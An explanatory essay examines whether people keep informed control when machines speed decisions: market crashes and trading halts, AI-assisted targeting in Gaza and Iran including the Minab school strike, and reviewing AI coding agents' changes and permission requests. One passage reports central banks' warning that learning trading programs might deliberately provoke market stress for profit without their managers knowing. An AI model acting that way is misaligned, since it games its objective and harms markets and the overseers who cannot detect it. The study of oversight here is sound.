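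Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving late as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they could not tell which prices were current, and come back when they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and they allow that the five-second pause may have been necessary for the data to recover. If the explanation is right, better information may have helped traders more than the extra time did.

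The regulators' staff published preliminary findings on 18 May and their full report on 30 September, almost five months after a crash that took less than five minutes. Scholars were still arguing about the cause nine years later. Traders could act well without knowing the cause, as long as they knew that no real event had made American companies worth a tenth less.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

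Knight Capital's trouble began with an ordinary software update. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August.

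The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, staff moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and they never retested the function. The update was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight servers. A technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

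At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who went bankrupt because no signal reached him, Knight had about an hour and a half to act on the emails, but it was nobody's job to check them.

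When the market opened, the eighth server started filling customers' orders over and over. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Senior staff saw at the opening that something was wrong, because a very large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell which one was responsible. Their monitoring display did not show the account's limit, and when trading was heavy it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

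The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, perhaps because the newest change is usually the first suspect. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, so the losses grew faster. Knight's staff had the authority and the time to intervene, but they acted without knowing the cause.

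Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS entirely without diagnosing the fault, but that would have cut off every customer whose orders went through it. Those orders made up about 1% of American share trading. The decision was hard to make in a few minutes with unreliable figures, and Knight had no guidance on when to make it. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear instructions beforehand.

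An automatic limit would have been better still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

SEC rules required trading firms to have automatic limits on their total exposure. Knight's compliance department began checking the firm against these rules before they took effect in July 2011 and concluded that it complied, but its staff had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could fail similarly. Knight had a year to deliberate, so the lack of time on 1 August explains only part of the failure.

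Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under those rules, according to the SEC (2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more, so Knight had to bear almost all of its losses.

### How trading halts and price bands work

After the Flash Crash, American regulators and exchanges deliberated about when trading should stop and wrote their decisions into rules that computers apply. Few other fields have used the remedy of setting rules in advance so thoroughly.

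The United States had introduced a market-wide trading halt in 1988, but it was not triggered on 6 May 2010. It required a fall of at least 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall did not stop trading. Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a temporary rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved 10% in five minutes. The exchanges then drafted a more elaborate system of price bands. The SEC approved it in May 2012, and it came into use from April 2013.

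For a share in a large company, the bands work like this:

1. A computer averages the prices of recent trades, normally those of the last five minutes. Suppose the average is $40.
2. It sets a band 5% either side of the average, from $38 to $42. (The band is 10% for most smaller companies, and wider for very cheap shares.)
3. The exchanges refuse to complete any trade outside the band.
4. If the lowest price that any seller is asking drops to $38, a 15-second clock starts. Trading can go on inside the band, and buyers can take up the offers at $38.
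5. If those offers are still there after 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes, and an auction restarts it.

Under these rules, Accenture's share price could not have fallen from about $40 to one cent in three minutes. The price bands also prevent many of the trades that exchanges would otherwise have to cancel.

The revised market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

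Each length gives different participants time to act. Fifteen seconds gives programs and fast traders a chance to step in. In five minutes, a trader can check whether a company has announced anything, and in fifteen, a firm's managers can discuss how much risk to take. In 2010, firms paused on their own. Because these pauses apply to everyone, no firm loses business by stopping to think, and nobody has to trade in a market that many buyers have left, as they did then.

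But these rules respond only to prices. In 75 of the 154 stocks Knight traded, its unwanted trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Price bands would probably have missed its trades in many of the other 79, so stopping that kind of error requires a limit on the firm.

### March 2020 and other tests

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

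| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Prices ended below the 7% trigger on three of the four days, but this doesn't mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was a real reason for shares to lose value and a fifteen-minute pause could not change that. It is hard to say how much the halts helped, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

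The main objection to halts is that they can make investors sell sooner. Suppose the market is down 6% and an investor needs to sell today. If trading may stop at 7%, the investor has a reason to sell at once, and if enough others do the same, their selling causes the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Once trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, sellers knew that another fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next morning. The market hit both limits on two days in the rule's first week. On the second day, it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that night.

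The American working group found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. The design may partly explain this, since a seller facing a halt at 7% can trade again 15 minutes later, and the market closes for the day only if the decline reaches 20%. China's failure therefore seems to be stronger evidence against closely spaced thresholds than against halts in general.

Price bands have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, they triggered almost 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds. When trading is paused in some of the shares a fund holds, traders can't easily work out what the fund is worth, so a pause that gives them more time may also leave them with less information. On 3 June 2024, the industry's system published faulty bands after a software update, and Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each briefly traded at $185. The exchange cancelled those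 trades.

The rules also leave gaps. On 7 April 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs sent American shares up sharply for several minutes, until the White House denied it. The market-wide halt could not have helped, because it responds only to falls. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) expected the reforms to help but did not rule out another flash crash with a different trigger.

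### Replacing continuous trading with auctions

Trading halts slow markets only in emergencies. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed slowing them slightly but permanently. Exchanges now process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster than everyone else gets all the profit from a trading opportunity.

Suppose a firm offers to sell shares of a fund at $100.01 each, and news makes them worth $100.10. The firm will try to withdraw its offer before faster traders can accept it. If one of them buys first, the firm loses nine cents a share. It protects itself by charging everyone slightly more or by offering fewer shares. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of such races in the E-mini before the crash, since prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought.

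Budish and colleagues studied the same race to trade on price gaps between the E-mini and the S&P 500 fund. They found that a typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on faster connections just to keep up with each other.

Their remedy is to collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all in one auction at a single price. A speed advantage then matters only if the news arrives so late in the interval that the faster trader can react and the slower one can't:

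share of cases in which speed matters = speed advantage / auction interval

With an auction every 0.1 seconds, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than a rival will be the only one of the two to see the news in time in one case in a thousand (0.0001 / 0.1). In the other cases, several traders have seen the news by the time of the auction and must compete on price, so the firm with the outdated offer loses much less.

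One objection is that the auctions would have to replace continuous trading nearly everywhere. If a single exchange adopted them, its customers would not know for a tenth of a second whether their orders had gone through, while prices elsewhere kept moving. Investors who want certainty might therefore prefer a continuous market. There is also some evidence against auctions from Taiwan, where the stock exchange used to hold one every five seconds but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

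Even if the proposal worked perfectly, it would not make human decisions better informed. Almost 2,700 auctions would have taken place during the four and a half minutes of the Flash Crash, too many for any trader to think about each one. Programs would have had more time to process the flood of data, which might have kept some buyers in the market. But Waddell & Reed's program would still have sold in fixed proportion to trading volume, whatever the price.

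### Warnings about AI trading

The selling program of 2010 followed a single instruction that anyone could read, but central banks now worry about trading programs that learn their own strategies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without their managers intending it or knowing. The committee also accepted that AI could make markets more efficient.

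The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned in October 2025 about firms' reliance on a few suppliers of AI. If many firms use the same model, they may all sell at once, much as many firms' systems paused at once in 2010. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had suggested that regulators and exchanges consider whether AI-driven trading calls for new kinds of trading halt.

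The existing halts should still catch a sudden collapse, because they depend on price, regardless of why a program sold. They would do little to stop a program that learned to profit from a series of 4% falls, because none would reach a limit. Someone would have to notice the pattern and work out which program was responsible, and investigators needed almost five months to explain the much simpler events of 2010.

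## Choosing bombing targets with AI in Gaza and Iran

The exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the Flash Crash, but an air strike can't be undone, so an army has to catch its mistakes before it fires. In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and American militaries used software to pick out or process targets far faster than their staff could have by hand. Both militaries say that people made the final decisions, but people in that role may still lack the time or information to make an informed decision.

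### From intelligence to strike

Soldiers call the steps between finding a target and hitting it the "kill chain". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the steps that American soldiers practise. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, can help with all of them. The table combines this list with descriptions of Maven from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

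| Step | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Label objects in drone and satellite images |
| Identify and locate it | Put data from many sensors on one map |
| Decide whether it is a lawful target | Show the stored intelligence, which people then have to judge |
| Set its priority | Sort and rank targets by type or importance |
| Choose a weapon | Compare the available options by distance, fuel and time to strike |
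| Approve the strike | Pass the request up the chain of command |
| Strike and assess the damage | Collect damage reports and produce new target lists |

Much of the time saved comes from gathering and transferring information faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Deciding whether a target is lawful is harder to speed up. Software can show an officer everything on file about a building within a second, but somebody still has to judge how people are using it today, and the files may not contain the answer.

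The time available for that judgment depends on the target. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, but planners can study a building for weeks before a war if their own government chooses when the war starts.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. Abraham (2024) reports that the army used the system to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

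Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics typical of militants they had. People with high scores became potential targets, and Fortune (2024) reports that the list had as many as 37,000 names at one point. A separate system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a person on the list had gone home, often to their family, according to The Conversation.

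The officers said intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. According to Longreads (2024), which printed an extract from the article, officers had no duty to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

Testing a machine on a sample and deciding beforehand when to defer to it can be a sensible way to save time. But if the testimony is accurate, the army made its policy knowing roughly how often the machine would mark the wrong person. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong.

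One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, quotes the same officer as saying, "I had zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Another officer, whom Common Dreams identifies only as B., said officers had done more checks at first.

In those 20 seconds, the officer mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups do not recruit women. This check can catch only women whom Lavender marked by mistake. Suppose one in twenty of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to a woman. The check would remove 185 names and leave 3,515 wrong ones, so the list would still be less than 91% accurate. The check could not have caught a male civil defence worker, even though Lavender's data reportedly included some civil defence workers.

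The officer may have had more than 20 seconds per target. Checking sixty targets a day at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. In a ten-hour shift with no other duties, the officer could have spent ten minutes on each. The officers presumably did have other duties, but they also told Abraham that they checked so little because the list was very long and most of the people on it were unimportant. Skipping a check can make sense when mistakes have minor consequences, but here the consequences were minor only for the person doing the checking.

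The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would comply with international law and the military's own rules. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024) reports the military's position that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

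Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The two sides disagree mainly about how officers used it. The officers are anonymous and Fortune could not verify their claims, while the military has an obvious interest in denying them. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination and some officers skipped it. Records of how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would help settle the matter.

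Even if the data were only advisory, officers could have deferred to them, as the students in the flight simulator did with their aid.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. By 8 April, the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

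Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that the tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds.

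The geographer Craig Jones, who studies kill chains, calls this kind of acceleration "decision compression". Planning that once took days or weeks fits into a much shorter period, and operations that used to follow one another happen at the same time. Jones says the result is "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". The term covers both faster data gathering by software, which can help officers reach an informed decision sooner, and shorter schedules set by commanders, which can leave officers too little time to reach one.

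Cooper was talking about processes and did not say how long the final decisions took, but Vision of Humanity treats his remark as apparent confirmation that the military had reached a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

That goal appears in Probasco's study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If units dismissed nine targets in ten, 1,000 decisions would lead to 100 strikes. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, and attributes it to CSET. This version is more familiar, but it leaves out the dismissals and implies that one person makes every decision.

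The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 comes from the same paragraph of Probasco's study. The corps showed that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The smaller cell did this in exercises, where a wrong choice kills nobody, and the study gives no error rates with the comparison. Engineers from the software companies also worked beside the soldiers. By 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were making a stronger claim, that the earlier work had "required" a team of 2,000.

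### What the rates can show

A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. One person making them all would have time for little more than a glance at each. If 20 people shared them, each decision could take 72 seconds, and with 2,000 people it could take two hours. These times assume that one person handles each decision; if an analyst and a lawyer both had to review every target, each of the 20 would have only 36 seconds per review.

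Striking 1,000 targets in Iran in a day means one every 86 seconds on average, and striking 13,000 in 38 days means one every 4.2 minutes. Each review can take longer than the time between strikes, because many people can review different targets at once. For example, if each target spends two days under review and the military strikes one every 4.2 minutes, about 680 targets are under review at any moment.

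The average scrutiny depends on how much staff time goes into the reviews:

review time per target = (reviewers × hours each reviewer works) / targets

At 13,000 targets in 38 days, the military strikes about 342 a day. Ten reviewers working ten hours a day could spend 17.5 minutes on each target, and two hundred could spend nearly six hours. The public total of targets struck would be the same with either team. Both teams would also spend some of their time reviewing targets that the military then decided not to strike.

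Work done before the war matters too, especially for strikes on the first day. Planners may have studied a building for weeks, in which case approving the strike could reasonably take a minute. Or they may have relied on a database entry that nobody had checked for years, as happened at Minab. The rate of strikes doesn't show which they did.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg reporters on condition of anonymity.

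The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, it had its own entrances and walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The main American targeting database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

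Officials' explanations changed over the year. In March, according to Klare, they told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two sources who said that commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to build target lists, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

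By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were also blaming overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The explanations from March and September can both be right. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, but if staff skipped a check because they expected the software to do it, they made an omission error.

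CNN's sources described a different failure, in which a commander sees that a record is out of date but decides not to spend time on the problem and approves the strike anyway. Both failures may have occurred, since the warnings CNN described were in the databases and the people using Maven may not have seen them.

The United States chose the pace. The officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In past conflicts staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, who distinguished a rush to hit pre-planned targets from a response to an attack that leaves no time to plan. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado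 was responding to what it believed was a missile about to hit it, whereas the school in Minab had stood in the same place for years.

### What would have caught the mistake

An officer who spent an extra hour rereading the database entry would have found the same wrong classification. A useful check needed information from another source, just as officers in 1980 needed sensor data that had not passed through the faulty chip. Such information was easy to find for Minab, where the school had a website, appeared on Google Maps, and had a playground visible in satellite images that anyone could buy. NDTV cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because commercial images already showed the soccer pitch in 2018.

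Checking targets also required people assigned to do it. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-protection team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

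A rough calculation shows how much the cuts could matter. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in under two days, while one person would need more than two weeks. If only two days were available, the review load would be about 0.8 for the team of ten and 8.3 for one person. Ten minutes might be enough to notice a playground, but a full review of the risks to civilians would take much longer.

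Software could do part of this check almost instantly, for example by blocking any target whose record nobody had verified in the past two years. If CNN's sources are right, a warning alone would not have been enough, because commanders in a hurry could override it. A block would also have held up real military targets with old records, perhaps hundreds, and commanders would have had to assign more people to check them or attack fewer targets on the first day.

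Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work. Tools like these could easily find more outdated records than a small, tired staff would. But they can only use the information they receive, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a system that did not feed the targeting database.

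### The case for speed

Militaries collect far more information than people can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Without machines to look through them quickly, most of those images would never be examined. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error, so slowing down would not necessarily make an army more careful.

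Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, makes the best argument that speed can improve judgment. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that before this technology, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous.

Suppose staff used to spend 97 minutes gathering data on each target and 3 minutes analysing it, and software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes. If they still spend 100 minutes on each target, they can analyse the data for 90 minutes, 30 times as long as before. If they still spend only 3 minutes on analysis, they can process nearly eight times as many targets. Cukor's argument shows that longer analysis is possible, but commanders decide how to use the time saved, and the demand for an overwhelming assault on Iran pushed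 them toward processing more targets.

Planners wanted a fast campaign to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American officials told reporters that continual strikes would keep those forces from recovering. A fast campaign might also end a war sooner and save lives on both sides. These benefits are hard to test because nobody can observe how a slower war would have gone.

Whether faster targeting leads to more mistaken strikes depends on how commanders use the speed. If they use Maven to hit a fixed list of targets in less time, mistakes increase only if the checking gets worse. If they use it to hit ten times as many targets, the share of strikes that are mistaken has to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same.

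### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics think the checking gets worse. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on whatever the machine recommends. The testimony about Lavender describes something very close to this.

But experiments have found that time pressure makes people rely on machines more in some conditions and less in others. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven in the exercises switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. These soldiers had worked closely with the developers and could see how the system's performance changed, for example in different weather. The staff at Central Command who expected Maven to find stale intelligence seem to have understood their system less well.

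An army could test whether its approvals are a formality by planting known errors, as Reid and colleagues suggested for AI agents. In an exercise, testers could add a few schools with outdated military labels to a list of 1,000 targets and count how many the reviewers approve. They could then repeat it with more reviewers or a slower schedule to find out how much time the reviewers need. This would measure human control much better than counting strikes per day.

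### The inquiries

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, so the law takes into account how much time an attacker has. A commander under fire may be able to check very little. Lack of time is a weaker defence when planners could have examined a building at any time before a war their own side started.

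In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in this duty at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a second strike the same day. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles did not hit it by missing the base next door.

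The mission's report is not binding. In Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman dismisses the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and says only Iran committed war crimes in the conflict. Cooper had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. An active base on the other side of the wall would not make the school a military target.

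Lawyers began analysing the strike within a month. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argued that the law of armed conflict demands taking the strike seriously, to learn from it and prevent the next failure. Learning from it is difficult without the Pentagon's findings. The Pentagon began its investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

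The Pentagon committed itself to Maven before the investigation was finished. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a formal programme with a long-term place in the budget. Three days later, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played in choosing the school, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Congress has had months to consider the request, but unless the Pentagon releases the report before the vote, members will have to decide without knowing what its investigators learned about Maven's role at Minab.

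## Programmers reviewing the work of AI coding agents

The officers who approved targets in Iran were under orders to move fast, and nobody could undo their mistakes. Programmers, by contrast, can usually leave a change until tomorrow, and they can often remove it if it turns out badly. If speed keeps programmers from making informed decisions, it is probably because they have too many decisions to make.

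An AI coding agent writes software. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and tries again if something fails. The result is a proposed change to the team's shared code, called a pull request. In a code review, someone other than the author reads the change, comments on it, and approves it or asks for corrections. The team then merges the approved change into the shared code. Reviewers look for bugs, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that reviews also spread knowledge of the code through a team and help newcomers learn it.

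### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

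The number of changes the average active developer proposed each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

Across the company, the number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If each review takes as long as before and each reviewer spends as many hours on reviews, the review load rises about 2.1-fold. If the time per review instead grows in proportion to the length of the median change, the load rises 3.6-fold. Nobody measured the load at the start, so it is unclear whether it passed 1, the level above which reviewers fall behind. A team that started at 0.4 would reach 0.83 on the first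 assumption, and could still keep up, but 1.44 on the second.

He and his colleagues also recorded what share of changes people reviewed, and how they reviewed them. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the table applies the approximate percentages to these two numbers.

| What people did | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
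| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, 65 commented reviews is about 43 for the same number of people who used to write 39. He and colleagues found much the same when they looked at the median reviewer, who commented on about three changes a month throughout but roughly doubled the number of silent approvals. It looks as if each person had a nearly fixed capacity for detailed reviewing, and the extra changes went elsewhere. (A silent approval isn't always careless, since a good change may need no comment.)

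AI reviewed many of the extra changes. The share of changes it reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final outcome than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% includes waiting time, so reviewers didn't necessarily work 20% longer on each change.

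Detailed review never returned to its earlier speed. The slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment used to take more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved because fewer changes went through detailed review.

### What happened to quality

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly across the company. That share should have risen if reviewers had started letting through many more bad changes.

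He and colleagues also found that within a week of an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same place than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because these measures miss service failures, undiscovered bugs, and code that has become harder to maintain. The company may also have used AI mostly for safer changes, or applied its AI label mostly to those changes.

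The causal claims also need care. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. In their preferred estimate, AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase in output, much less than the raw figure of 2.09. Using two stricter methods, they found a smaller effect of starting to use AI, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The trends in reviewing had no comparison group. The data come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so He and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound.

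The company chose this pace and could have changed it. But it set its target by the number of changes merged, however carefully people had reviewed them, if at all. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers get used to AI-written code and stop reading it closely. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in public software projects. The share of changes these reviewers approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviewing period to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

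Approval of agents' changes rose between January and June 2025, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers weren't simply getting more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains why reviewers approve more changes and comment less. They argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But reviewers also comment less when they find fewer problems, so the decline in comments could mean that the code got better. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that better agents would make the rising approvals rational.

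Agarwal and colleagues found an opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. The two findings can both be true, since people could be reviewing more of the agents' changes but reading each one less closely.

For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's changes, depending on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer.

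### Approving an agent's actions one by one

People may also have to make decisions while an agent is still working. Many coding agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, which can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on how people answer the coding agent's requests for approval. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

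Users approved 97% of the requests, which proves little if most of them were harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment, and each received one clearly dangerous request. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after they had answered at least 50 others.

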